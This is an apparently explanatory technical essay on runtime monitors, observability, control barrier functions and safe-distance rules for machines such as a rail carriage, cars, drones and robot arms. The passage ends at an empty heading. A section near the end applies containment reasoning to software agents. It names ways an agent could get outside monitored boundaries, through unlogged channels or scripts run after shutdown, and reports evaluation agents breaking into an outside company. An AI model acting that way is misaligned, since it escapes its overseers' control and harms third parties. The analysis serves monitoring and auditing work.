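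The second experiment concerned a conveyor belt with a hidden, permanent fault. Processing an item takes 8 to 10 time units on a normal belt and 7 to 9 on a faulty one. The monitor could time each start, stop and move only to within an interval of 2 units. The timing of one item is often consistent with both kinds of belt, but the timings of several items together can reveal the fault. In one record, an item starts at 1 and stops between 8 and 10. If the belt is normal, the next item can't start before 11 or stop before 19. When the second stop comes between 16 and 18, the belt must be faulty. Over 1,000 runs of a faulty belt, the monitor sometimes detected the fault after two observations, and the slowest detection took 77.

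The third experiment measured how computation time grows with the number of jobs sharing two resources. The slowest verdict took 0.1 milliseconds with two jobs and 1.3 seconds with nine. The larger model would be too slow for a monitor for the carriage, which receives a new line every 10 milliseconds.

In all three experiments, the records came from runs that obeyed the assumptions. The results therefore show how much true assumptions help, but not how the monitor performs when an assumption is false. If the record contradicts a false assumption, the monitor reports "out-of-model". Otherwise, it may give a wrong verdict without warning. For example, if opening the valve doesn't prevent overheating, the monitor will still report "satisfied" at 16 s, and later readings may never contradict that verdict because no sensor shows overheating.

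Even when a contradiction appears, it may come too late. Suppose the carriage's brake has worn down from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², and the carriage starts braking from 2 m/s at 0.45 m from the fence. The old brake would have stopped it in 0.40 m, but the worn one needs 0.50 m. After 0.2 s, the worn brake has reduced the speed by 0.8 m/s, instead of the 1.0 m/s expected from the old brake. Each of the two speed readings can be off by 0.05 m/s, so a measured reduction of 0.9 m/s would be consistent with either brake. By then the carriage has travelled 0.32 m and cannot stop before the fence.

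### Estimating risk

Under the three-verdict rule, one compatible run, however unlikely, is enough to make the verdict "unknown". If the probabilities of events are known, the checker can estimate the danger instead. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) does this for systems in which some steps have known probabilities and others are choices with no assigned probabilities.

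Their example is an aircraft coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft's perception software reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, which fall as the aircraft gets closer. Nobody knows the probability that the vehicle's driver will wait, so the model leaves this open. Each state has a risk $r$, for example the probability of a crash within a certain number of steps. The monitor computes

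$$R(\tau) = \sup_{\sigma} \sum_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\pi \mid \tau)\cdot r(\text{last state of } \pi)$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of observations, $\pi$ ranges over the paths the system could have taken, and $\sigma$ is one way of making all the open choices. For each $\sigma$, the monitor averages the risk over the paths, weighting each by its probability given the observations. It then takes the highest average over all $\sigma$ and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

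The difference from the three verdicts is large in this example. After three observations of the vehicle moving across, the set of possible states still includes the most dangerous one, with the vehicle in the middle and the aircraft closest to the runway. For one way of making the choices, the probability of that state is only about 0.0001. With the threshold at zero, the monitor would still raise an alarm, because any possible state with some risk is enough to trigger it.

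Such a monitor is harder to build than one that handles only probabilities or only open choices. A monitor tracks a set of states when there are only open choices, and a single probability distribution over states when there are only probabilities. With both, it must track a set of distributions, and Junges and colleagues construct systems with $2n+1$ states for which this set has $2^n$ extreme points. Discarding the less risky distributions isn't safe in general, because any of them may become the worst case after later observations. Ignoring unlikely states isn't safe either. In one of their examples, the next observation can come only from a state with probability 1/4, so a monitor that had ignored that state would classify the observation as impossible.

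Their alternative is to reprocess the whole record each time. They unroll the model into one copy per observation and send every path that contradicts an observation back to the start. The risk is then the highest probability of reaching a bad outcome in the unrolled model, which linear programming can compute in polynomial time. But memory use grows with the length of the record, and the carriage produces more than eight million lines a day, so a practical monitor would have to summarize or discard old lines.

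The estimate is also only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Errors in these probabilities are harder to notice than a false assumption about what is possible, because if the model gives every reading at least a small probability in every state, no record can contradict it outright.

### When readings determine a linear state

For linear systems, a standard calculation shows whether a record determines the hidden state. Suppose the state $x$ has $n$ components and

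$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t$$

The first reading is $y_0 = Hx_0$, the second is $y_1 = HFx_0 + HBu_0$, and so on. The checker knows the matrices and the recorded actions, so it can subtract the terms that contain $u$. What remains of the first $n$ readings is $O x_0$, where

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} H \\ HF \\ \vdots \\ HF^{\,n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

The readings determine $x_0$ if and only if $O$ has rank $n$, that is, $n$ linearly independent rows. Further readings can't raise the rank, because $F^n$ is a linear combination of lower powers of $F$ by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem.

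The carriage's state consists of position and speed. With time step $\Delta t$, a position sensor alone and a speed sensor alone give

$$O_{\text{position}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & \Delta t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O_{\text{speed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has rank 2, so position readings also determine the speed. The second has rank 1, and speed readings alone can't determine the position, because two carriages that start a metre apart and move identically produce the same speed readings forever. The silent pump likewise produces the same record with and without an error.

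The rank condition assumes exact readings, so passing it does not show how precisely the hidden state can be estimated. If positions are off by up to 0.02 m, the difference between two readings is off by up to 0.04 m. With readings 0.01 s apart, the speed estimate can be off by 4 m/s, which makes it useless. With readings a second apart, it can be off by only 0.04 m/s, provided the carriage accelerated as commanded in between.

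That proviso fails if someone pushes the carriage or its wheels slip. Engineers call such influences unknown inputs and add a term $E d_t$ to the equation for $x_{t+1}$. Each reading still gives the checker a new equation, but each time step now also brings a new unknown. If $O_k$ collects the effects of the starting state on the readings up to step $k$, and $N_k$ those of the unknown inputs, the readings determine $x_0$ only if

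$$\mathrm{rank}\,(O_k \;\; N_k) = n + \mathrm{rank}\,N_k$$

In other words, no change in the starting state can be masked by a suitable choice of unknown inputs.

The carriage with a position sensor passes the original test but fails this one. Suppose an unknown push acts on it, constant within each time step. After $k$ steps there are $k+1$ position readings but $k+2$ unknowns: the starting position, the starting speed and $k$ pushes. A carriage that swings back and forth but is at the same place for every reading gives the same data as one standing still.

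A limit on the pushes largely solves the problem. If no push accelerates the carriage by more than 1 m/s², exact position readings every 0.01 s determine its speed to within 0.005 m/s. One reason to include actions in a record is that the controller's own commands would otherwise be unknown inputs too.

### The carriage with only a speed sensor

Suppose the carriage loses its position sensor. The checker knows that it started at 0 m, but pushes and slipping wheels make the commands a poor guide to its movement, so the checker has to rely on the speed sensor. Assume that each speed reading $s_i$ gives the average speed since the previous reading, to within 0.05 m/s. Adding up the distances gives an estimated position $\hat p_t$, and the error grows with time:

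$$\hat p_t = \sum_i s_i\,\Delta t, \qquad |p_t - \hat p_t| \le 0.05\,t$$

After 10 seconds, the position is uncertain by 0.5 m either way. If the sensor has read a steady 0.16 m/s, the estimate is 1.60 m and the true position is between 1.10 m and 2.10 m. The fence, at 2.00 m, is within that range, so the verdict on "the carriage has stayed inside the fence so far" is "unknown". The verdict was "satisfied" until about 9.5 s, when the highest possible position reached the fence. It would be "violated" at 10 s only if the estimate were at least 2.50 m.

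Standing still doesn't help, because a sensor reading of zero is also compatible with moving forwards at 0.05 m/s. Even if the sensor reads zero from the start, after 40 seconds the checker can no longer rule out a crossing.

The bound of 0.5 m assumes the worst case, in which every reading is off by the full 0.05 m/s in the same direction. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 m/s, they mostly cancel out, and the typical position error after 1,000 readings is about 9 mm. Under that assumption, a monitor that estimates risk would calculate almost no risk at 1.60 m. But if the sensor is badly calibrated and always reads 0.05 m/s too low, the carriage is actually at 2.10 m, and nothing in a record of speeds would show that the assumption was false.

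Sensing the carriage's position directly would reduce the position error more than any number of additional speed readings. Suppose switches at known points along the rail close when the carriage passes. Each switch resets the error to almost zero, and the error then grows again by 0.05 m every second. The carriage would have to pass a switch at least every two seconds to keep the error below 0.10 m.

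When a switch closes, the checker can also estimate where the carriage was shortly before. If a switch at 1.60 m closes at 10 s, the checker can work backwards to find that at 9.5 s the carriage was about 0.08 m further back, give or take 0.025 m, and so safely inside the fence. An audit can therefore change the verdict for the half second before the switch closed from "unknown" to "satisfied". A monitor that had to decide at 9.8 s whether to brake would not have had this information.

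## Staying inside a boundary

A position reading shows, within its margin of error, whether the carriage is behind the fence now, but whether the carriage can stay there also depends on how it moves.

Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* with a car on a bend. A steering angle that is wrong for a fraction of a second doesn't take the car off the road immediately, but it may put the car in a state from which no steering can keep it on the road.

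### Controlled invariant sets

Let $X$ be the set of states that a rule permits. A subset $S$ of $X$ is invariant under a controller if every run that starts in $S$ stays in $S$. It is controlled invariant if, from every state in $S$, some choice of actions keeps the system in $S$ forever. The largest controlled invariant set in $X$ contains exactly those states from which the controller can still obey the rule forever. From any other permitted state, the system will eventually violate the rule whatever the controller does.

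Showing that a set is invariant requires knowing what the controller will do. Controlled invariance depends only on the plant and the available actions, so a checker can compute it without knowing anything about the controller. If the recorded states lie in a controlled invariant set, safety was still possible at each of those moments, but this doesn't show that the controller would have taken the actions needed to stay safe.

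The carriage can brake at 5 m/s², so at speed $v$ towards the fence it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. If we count a stop exactly at the fence as inside, the largest controlled invariant set consists of the states with

$$p + \frac{v^2}{10} \le 2.00$$

for a carriage moving towards the fence, and $p \le 2.00$ for one at rest or moving away. At 1.0 m/s the last position in the set is 1.90 m, and at 2.0 m/s it is 1.60 m.

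For some machines, even standing still can be unsafe. Wabersich and colleagues use a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The pendulum has a mass of 2 kg and a length of 1 m, and the motor can apply at most 3 N·m of torque. The rule limits the pendulum's angle to 0.3 radians from upright. But gravity (10 m/s² in their model) pulls on the pendulum with a torque of $20\sin\theta$, which exceeds 3 N·m at any angle above about 0.15 radians. If the pendulum is at rest at 0.2 radians, it is within the limit, but the motor can't stop it from falling past 0.3 radians.

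One can compute the largest set by asking how large a margin the best possible actions would preserve. The value of a state $x_0$ is

$$V(x_0) = \sup_{u}\, \inf_{t \ge 0}\; \mathrm{margin}(x(t))$$

where the margin is the distance to the edge of $X$, and is negative outside it. The largest controlled invariant set consists of the states with $V \ge 0$. For an approaching carriage, $V$ is simply $2.00 - p - v^2/10$, the distance between the fence and the point where full braking would stop it. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues solved a differential equation for $V$ on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on a laptop. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state components, so this isn't practical for large systems.

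*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) uses a method that needs less computation. It starts from a small set that a simple backup controller is known to keep invariant, then adds every state from which that controller would reach the set within a fixed time without breaking the rule on the way. The resulting set is controlled invariant but may leave out some safe states.

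### The barrier condition

Suppose a smooth function $h$ is positive inside a set, zero on its edge and negative outside. By Nagumo's theorem (1942), a controller keeps the set invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing over time at any point on the edge, provided that the gradient of $h$ is nowhere zero there. This condition permits any behaviour in the interior, including racing towards the edge and braking at the last instant.

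A control barrier function gives a smoother test, which applies everywhere in the set:

$$h'(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $h'$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The system may approach the edge, but only at a rate that falls to zero as it gets there. For $h$ to qualify as a barrier function, every state in the set must have at least one action that meets the condition.

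The distance to the fence, $2.00 - p$, doesn't work for the carriage. Its rate of change is $-v$, which the current acceleration can't affect. The margin after braking does work. With $h = 2.00 - p - v^2/10$, we get $h' = -v(1 + u/5)$, and if we choose $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the condition becomes

$$u \le 5\left(\frac{10h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 1.0 m/s, this allows full acceleration at 1.70 m, no acceleration at 1.80 m, and only braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 1.85 m. At 1.90 m, it requires full braking at 5 m/s².

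A checker can apply this inequality to every line of the record, but failing the test does not itself break the fence rule. If a carriage coasts at 1.0 m/s until 1.90 m and then brakes fully, it stops exactly at the fence, even though it failed the test from 1.80 m onwards. We chose the factor of 10, and with a larger factor the same carriage would have passed for longer.

### Braking with imperfect readings

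With perfect and continuous sensing, a carriage moving at 1.0 m/s must start braking at 1.900 m at the latest. The real carriage has reading errors, and its controller can change the acceleration only every 0.01 s. Suppose the record shows 1.0 m/s and the controller is free to do anything until the next reading. In the worst case, the carriage is 0.02 m further forward than the reading, moves at 1.05 m/s and accelerates at 5 m/s² for the whole period, reaching 1.10 m/s. It then needs this much room:

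| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Braking from the measured speed | $1.00^2/10$ | 0.10000 m |
| More braking, because the true speed may be 1.05 m/s | $1.05^2/10 - 1.00^2/10$ | 0.01025 m |
| Travel before the next reading | $1.05 \cdot 0.01 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 \cdot 0.01^2$ | 0.01075 m |
| More braking, for the speed gained in that time | $1.10^2/10 - 1.05^2/10$ | 0.01075 m |
| Position error | | 0.02000 m |
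| Total | | 0.15175 m |

The controller may therefore take any action at position readings up to $2.00 - 0.15175$, or about 1.848 m. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem prover to prove a stopping-distance rule with the same terms, except for the speed error. Braking deceleration has a larger effect than any of the errors. If wear has reduced it to 4 m/s², the total rises to 0.182 m and the limit moves back to 1.818 m.

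A checker can also test whether the carriage could still stop in time if it braked immediately. At a measured 1.0 m/s, the result is "satisfied" for position readings up to about 1.870 m, because the carriage could stop even with the worst-case errors in position and speed. If 5 m/s² is also the hardest it can brake, the result is "violated" above about 1.930 m and "unknown" between the two. A monitor that hands over to a fallback controller can't wait until 1.870 m, because the carriage may no longer have room to stop when the next line arrives.

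*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) gives general conditions for controllers that act only at fixed intervals. Whenever the system starts a period in the set $S$, every approved action must return it to $S$ by the end of the period without breaking the rule in between. The machine must also be able to carry out every approved action. If these conditions hold for one period, they hold for any number of periods. Fast numerical tools can compute such sets for large systems, but rounding errors or bugs may make the results wrong, so Hellwig and colleagues check the results with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

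### When no action suits every possible state

Uncertainty costs the carriage only some distance, because braking is the right response wherever it might be. Other systems are harder. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, consider the system $x' = x + u$, which drifts away from zero by itself and has to stay between −1 and 1. With $h = 1 - x^2$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, the barrier condition is

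$$1 - 3x^2 - 2xu \ge 0$$

Suppose that the estimate of $x$ is 0 and may be off by 0.6. The condition requires $u \le -0.067$ if $x$ is really 0.6, and $u \ge 0.067$ if it is −0.6. No action meets both requirements, although each can be met separately. A more lenient $\alpha$ would help here, but no $\alpha$ helps if the estimate may be off by 1, because the system may then be at either edge, and the two edges need pushes in opposite directions.

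A controlled invariant set may therefore no longer be invariant when the controller has only an estimate of the state. In a simulation by Nanayakkara and colleagues, a controller always chose an action that was safe for every state the system might be in, as long as such an action existed. From several starting points, it still drove the system into a region where no such action existed. To prevent this, they add further barriers that keep the system where a push in the same direction is right for every state it might be in. The proof assumes that the push can be as strong as necessary, which is not true of a carriage with limited braking force.

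Cosner and colleagues build the error into the barrier condition itself. If $\hat x$ is the estimated state, they require

$$h'(\hat x, u) - (a + b\,\lVert u \rVert) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x))$$

where $a$ and $b$ are proportional to the largest possible error. They also depend on how fast the terms of the condition can change from one state to another. The second term is there because the effect of an action may itself depend on the true state, so larger actions need more margin. In a simulation, a two-wheeled Segway drove at 1 m/s while its position estimate lagged 0.4 m behind the truth. With the ordinary condition, it left the safe set after 3 seconds, and with the corrected one it stayed inside. Nanayakkara and colleagues object that such bounds can be so cautious that they rule out every action when a safe one exists. In an earlier paper, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety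 Under State Uncertainty*, propose a barrier condition whose design doesn't require knowing the size of the error.

A controller can also narrow down the true state by using all its past readings. Yang and Ozay (2020), in *Efficient Safety Control Synthesis with Imperfect State Information*, avoid this because there can be too many belief supports (sets of states consistent with the past readings) to compute. Their simpler controller uses only the latest reading. It needs a single action that moves every state compatible with that reading into the safe region, far enough from the edge that the next reading is usable too. This condition can fail even when the system would stay safe. In one of their examples, the state never changes, so a system that starts safe stays safe, but their method finds no safe set because no action moves the state inwards.

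The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that had to taxi within 1 m of the centre line, using a camera under its belly. The design assumed that the camera software's errors would stay within 0.02 m and 0.007 radians, as they did for most images. During the test, the errors sometimes exceeded these limits when the aircraft was near the centre, because the landing gear hid part of the line. The aircraft still stayed within its bounds, since it can tolerate larger errors in the middle. The same errors near the edge could have been dangerous, and the proof wouldn't have covered them.

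If the sensors measure only part of the state, the controller must estimate the rest with an observer, a program that simulates the plant and continually corrects the simulation with the readings. Lesser and Abate (2016), in *Safety Verification of Output Feedback Controllers for Nonlinear Systems*, calculate how far a run based on such estimates can stray from one based on the true state. They then tighten the safety limits by that distance and design the controller as if the true state were available. Their observer converges quickly, but its estimates can be badly wrong at the start, so they also cap the size of the actions. A checker that uses a similar observer may therefore give unreliable results for the first moments of a record.

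### Boundaries that move

On a road, the boundary is often the car in front. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defines how far behind it a car must stay. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced the rules and makes the rear car responsible for the distance. For two cars in one lane, the minimum is

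$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is its greatest acceleration during that time, and $b_r$ is the braking it will then apply at least. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

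The first three terms repeat the carriage calculation without the reading errors. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it responds and then brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops, which gives the rear car more room than a fixed fence would.

If two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_r = 4$ m/s² and $b_f = 8$ m/s², the rear car has to stay at least $10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 \approx 40.4$ m behind.

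An auditor with the rear car's record can check much of this. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) separates quantities that change during a drive from parameters that are fixed for the scenario. The speeds and the distance change, and sensors can measure them. The rear car may be too close without having broken the rules, since another car may have just cut in. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that cars that are not at a safe distance must carry out a prescribed manoeuvre. The auditor can check whether the rear car responded within $\rho$, how fast it accelerated before responding and how hard it braked afterwards.

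The main objection is that the rear car has to assume a value for $b_f$, the hardest an unfamiliar front car can brake. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required distance in the example rises by 5 m. The claim that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² is a safety property, so a record may refute it but can't confirm it. If the front car brakes gently for a whole journey, the record doesn't show how hard it could have braked. An engineer could assume a very high $b_f$, but the car would then have to leave a longer gap, which other cars can cut into. An audit can therefore show that a car followed the rule with certain parameters, but evidence for the parameters has to come from elsewhere, such as brake tests.

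*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) describes the aim of RSS as guaranteeing that a car won't cause an accident, which is less than guaranteeing that it won't be in one. Mitsch and colleagues make a similar distinction for robots. Under "passive safety", a robot may be in a collision only if it was standing still when a moving obstacle hit it. But a robot could satisfy this by stopping where others can't avoid it, so "passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. This requires assumptions about their brakes and reaction times too.

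### Geofences and navigation integrity

A drone's geofence is a boundary in map coordinates, often with a height limit. The same braking calculation applies, with wind as an additional force, but the position error has no fixed bound like the carriage's 0.02 m. A satellite receiver's error changes during the flight because it depends on which satellites the receiver can pick up and on signal reflections from buildings.

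Aviation engineers treat this as a question of integrity, meaning how much one can trust a reported position. The receiver continually computes a protection level, a distance that the true error has only a very small, specified probability of exceeding without a warning. The operation has an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the navigation system must raise an alert, even if the position is accurate.

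Suppose a drone has to keep its measured position 15 m from the geofence and needs 9 m to react and stop. That leaves an alert limit of 6 m. In open country, the protection level might be 4 m. Between tall buildings, the receiver loses some satellites, and the protection level might rise to 8 m, which exceeds the limit. The drone may still be 15 m from the geofence, but its position data are no longer accurate enough to establish, with the required confidence, that it has 9 m in which to stop.

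Receivers can detect some faults by themselves. A position fix has four unknowns (three coordinates and the receiver's clock error), so four satellites are normally enough to determine it. The receiver can then predict a fifth satellite's measurement from the other four, and a mismatch suggests that one of the signals is faulty. With a sixth satellite, the receiver can often identify the faulty one.

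The protection level depends on assumptions about how often satellites fail and how large ordinary errors are. A hostile transmitter that imitates all the satellites consistently can shift the computed position without causing any mismatch. An auditor can check from the drone's log whether it responded whenever the protection level exceeded the alert limit. To check the protection level itself, the auditor needs an independent measurement of the drone's position, such as one from ground radar.

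### Losing sight of an obstacle

A sensor may also fail completely while an obstacle is nearby. In *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020) study the states from which a vehicle can stay safe even if it never observes the obstacle again. In their example, a car is tracking a cat, and ordinary planning may send the car through a place where the cat could have been, assuming the car can check for it on the way. If the camera fails halfway, that plan is no longer safe.

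They describe the problem as a game. The car commits to a whole sequence of actions, and the cat then chooses the worst possible response to it. If $d$ is the safety margin between them, the value of a starting situation is

$$V = \sup_{u_{\text{car}}}\; \inf_{u_{\text{cat}}}\; \min_{t} \; d\big(x_{\text{car}}(t),\, x_{\text{cat}}(t)\big)$$

The Eyes-Closed Safety Kernel is the set of starting situations with $V \ge 0$. To compute it, the method first finds everywhere the cat could be at each later moment, a region that grows with time. It then finds the starting situations from which the car can avoid this whole region.

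Suppose that a second cart on the carriage's rail can move at up to 0.5 m/s, and the carriage loses sight of it while approaching at 1.0 m/s. In the worst case, the gap closes at 1.5 m/s. The carriage can slow down and then reverse at 5 m/s² until it is retreating as fast as the cart can advance. By then the gap has shrunk by $1.5^2/10 = 0.225$ m. The carriage can avoid a collision if the gap was larger than that when it lost sight of the cart and there is enough rail behind it. How much rail is enough depends on how long the carriage goes without seeing the cart, so Laine and colleagues define the kernel over a fixed period.

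The guarantee applies only once the vehicle has detected that it has lost sight of the obstacle, and it relies on other methods for that detection. If a camera system wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence, nothing prompts the vehicle to act on the kernel. An auditor with the same readings would have no sign of the error either.

### How few commands are enough

A controller can sometimes stay inside a boundary with very few commands. A carriage that can still stop needs only one, full braking until it is at rest. The upright pendulum needs at least two, because it may lean either way. In *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization*, Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra (2026) ask how many distinct control signals a system needs, where each signal is a sequence of commands fixed in advance for a short period $T$. The theoretical lower limit is $e^{hT}$, where $h$ is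 the system's invariance entropy. A controller may therefore need more signals if it acts for longer without new sensor data.

They trained a network to divide the states of a simulated quadcopter into regions and to assign one signal to each region. The model has 12 state components, and each signal lasts 0.02 s. With 26 signals, the quadcopter stayed inside the set in 99.979% of 100,000 ten-second runs. A controller based on a regular grid needed 4,096 signals, 157 times as many, for almost the same result. In a separate experiment, they pushed the training towards fewer and fewer signals. Fourteen still worked, but with fewer than that, over 90% of runs left the set. That limit may be specific to their training method. (The paper's conclusion links the 157-fold reduction to 14 signals, but the comparison used 26.)

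The sensors then only have to show which region the quadcopter is in. A second network estimated the region from images of a printed marker. The quadcopter stayed inside the boundary in about 99% of runs with images of 65 by 65 pixels, but in only about 58% with images of 40 by 40.

Yuceel and colleagues also have an algorithm that can prove a controller never leaves the set. The proof applies to a simplified model that replaces the trigonometric functions in the real equations with polynomials. Some controllers that passed still left the set in up to 0.01% of simulated runs, which the paper attributes to errors that build up as the simulation calculates the motion step by step.

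### Files, hosts and accounts

For a software agent, the boundary is a set of permitted files, hosts and accounts. There is no distance to the boundary and no braking, so a single action can take the agent outside. A log entry may not show whether the agent is inside now, even though it has no measurement error, unlike a reading of a carriage's position. The entry usually records a name, and the name may refer to something outside the boundary. A file in a permitted folder may be a link to one elsewhere, and a permitted host name may lead to a different machine tomorrow.

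An agent can also be inside the boundary but no longer able to stay there. Suppose it writes a script to a permitted folder, and a scheduled job with wider access runs everything in that folder at midnight. All of the agent's actions were permitted, but at midnight its script will act outside the boundary, even if the agent is switched off at eleven. A controlled invariant set for a software agent therefore has to account for what other programs will do with anything the agent leaves behind.

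A log can prove containment only over the channels it records. If it covers the agent's network connections but not a shared folder that another program uploads, a run in which data left through the folder can produce the same log as one in which nothing left. The verdict on "no data left" is then "unknown", however long and clean the log is. The checker can return "satisfied" only by assuming that no unrecorded channel exists. The agent's log can't establish this, because it depends on how the machine is configured. An operator can make the assumption more plausible by blocking all traffic except through one gateway that logs everything, and then testing the block. Shields that check an agent's tool calls are likewise limited to the actions that pass through them.

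Records kept outside the boundary can reveal a crossing that the operator has missed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An auditor checking whether an agent stayed inside should therefore ask for logs from the systems it might have reached, as well as from the machine it ran on.

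## Limits on contact force and pressure

A boundary rule suits a machine that does not need to touch anyone. A robot that passes parts to a worker shares space with the worker's hands and arms, and will eventually bump into them. Its safety rule therefore limits the force and pressure of contact instead of forbidding contact.

### Five kinds of limit

"Bounded contact" can mean at least five different rules, and a robot can follow one while breaking another. For example, a flat pad pressing on someone's arm with 30 N does no harm, but a needle pressing with the same force pierces the skin because the force is concentrated on a tiny area.

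| Limit | Sensors that bear on it | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| No touching | Cameras, laser scanners, light curtains | People hidden from view |
| Force | Wrist force sensor, joint torque sensors, motor current | Very short peaks, forces that cancel out |
| Pressure | Tactile skin | Contacts outside the skin or smaller than one sensing cell |
| Energy transferred | Speed sensors, combined with known masses | The mass and stiffness of the body part |
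| Clamping time | Any force sensor, with a clock | Whether the person could have pulled away |

A wrist force sensor, which sits between the arm and its tool, measures forces on the tool accurately but doesn't respond when the robot's elbow hits someone. Joint torque sensors respond to contacts along the whole arm, but only through the turning effect of each contact on the joints. Motor current is cheaper to use because most motor drives already measure it, but friction in the gears can mask a light contact. Tactile skin, a layer of many small pressure cells, is the only one of these that measures how a force spreads over an area.

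The carriage's record is well suited to checking clamping time. The rule "no force above 140 N for longer than 0.5 s" sets a time limit, so a finite record can show a violation, and half a second contains 50 readings. A blow that lasts a few milliseconds is much harder to check.

### Inferring force from torque and speed

Most robot arms have no touch-sensitive skin and many have no wrist force sensor, so engineers infer outside forces from how the robot moves. They often use a momentum observer, a short calculation that runs alongside the controller.

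For the carriage, momentum is $P = mv$, and it changes at a rate equal to the total force:

$$P' = F_{\text{motor}} + F_{\text{ext}}$$

A checker that knows the motor force could calculate the acceleration from two consecutive speed readings and solve for the outside force $F_{\text{ext}}$. But each reading may be off by 0.05 m/s, so the acceleration may be off by 10 m/s² and the force by 100 N. The momentum observer avoids calculating acceleration. It keeps a running estimate $r$ of the outside force:

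$$r(t) = K\left[P(t) - P(0) - \int_0^t (F_{\text{motor}} + r)\,dt'\right]$$

The bracket compares the momentum the carriage has actually gained with the momentum that the motor and the estimated outside force should have given it. Differentiating both sides and substituting for $P'$ gives

$$r' = K(F_{\text{ext}} - r)$$

The estimate $r$ therefore moves towards the true force, and it moves faster when the gap is larger. After a steady push begins, $r$ reaches 63% of the push's force in $1/K$ seconds. A larger $K$ makes the observer respond faster but also makes it more sensitive to errors in the speed readings. With $K = 10$ per second, $r$ takes 0.1 seconds to reach 63%, and those errors can shift it by at most 10 N.

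For an arm with several joints, $q$ is the list of joint angles, $\tau$ the motor torques and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ the torques from outside contact. The equation of motion is

$$M(q)\,q'' + C(q,q')\,q' + g(q) = \tau + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

where $M$ describes the arm's inertia, $C$ the forces that arise because the joints move together, and $g$ gravity. The momentum is now $P = M(q)\,q'$. Since the inertia changes with the arm's posture, $P' = M'q' + Mq''$. In the standard form of these equations $M' = C + C^{\top}$, and substituting for $Mq''$ leaves

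$$P' = \tau + C^{\top}q' - g + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

Everything on the right except $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ comes from the record or a model of the arm, so the same construction works with $\tau + C^{\top}q' - g$ in place of the motor force. The observer uses the plant's equations and the motor torques, but no information about how the controller chose those torques.

*Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) uses this observer to decide when each finger of a robot hand has touched an object. The method declares a contact when a finger has almost stopped and the estimated outside torque exceeds a threshold. On the physical hand, a tactile sensor signal also counts as contact. This torque-and-speed rule works for grasping but would be a poor safety check by itself, because it doesn't register a contact when a finger knocks something aside without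 stalling.

### What the observer misses

Different contacts can produce the same joint torques. A torque of 10 N·m at the shoulder could come from 20 N acting half a metre away or from 100 N acting 10 cm away. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) therefore treats detecting a collision, locating it and measuring its force as separate tasks. The observer partly helps with location. A contact normally affects only the joints between it and the robot's base, so the pattern of torques shows which link is touching something.

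Finding the exact point of contact is harder. In a plane, a contact at a single point has three unknowns: two force components and a position. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) points out that a chain with two joints supplies only two torques, too few to determine all three.

Some contacts produce no torque at the arm's joints. If a gripper crushes a finger between its jaws, the finger pushes the jaws apart with equal and opposite forces. These cancel at the wrist, so neither a wrist sensor nor the arm's joints show the squeeze. A force along a fully stretched arm can also pass through the joint axes and produce no torque. The observer can't check a pressure limit either, because its data don't include contact area.

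Errors in the robot model look like contact. If a carriage has 15 N of friction that the model omits, the observer's estimate shows a steady 15 N push against the motion. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) includes friction in the model, but its estimate converges to the true outside force only if the friction, gravity and inertia terms are accurate. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) tries to separate the part of the estimated force caused by collisions from the part caused by all other disturbances. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms from small model errors, but causes more light contacts to be missed.

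### From a force limit to a speed limit

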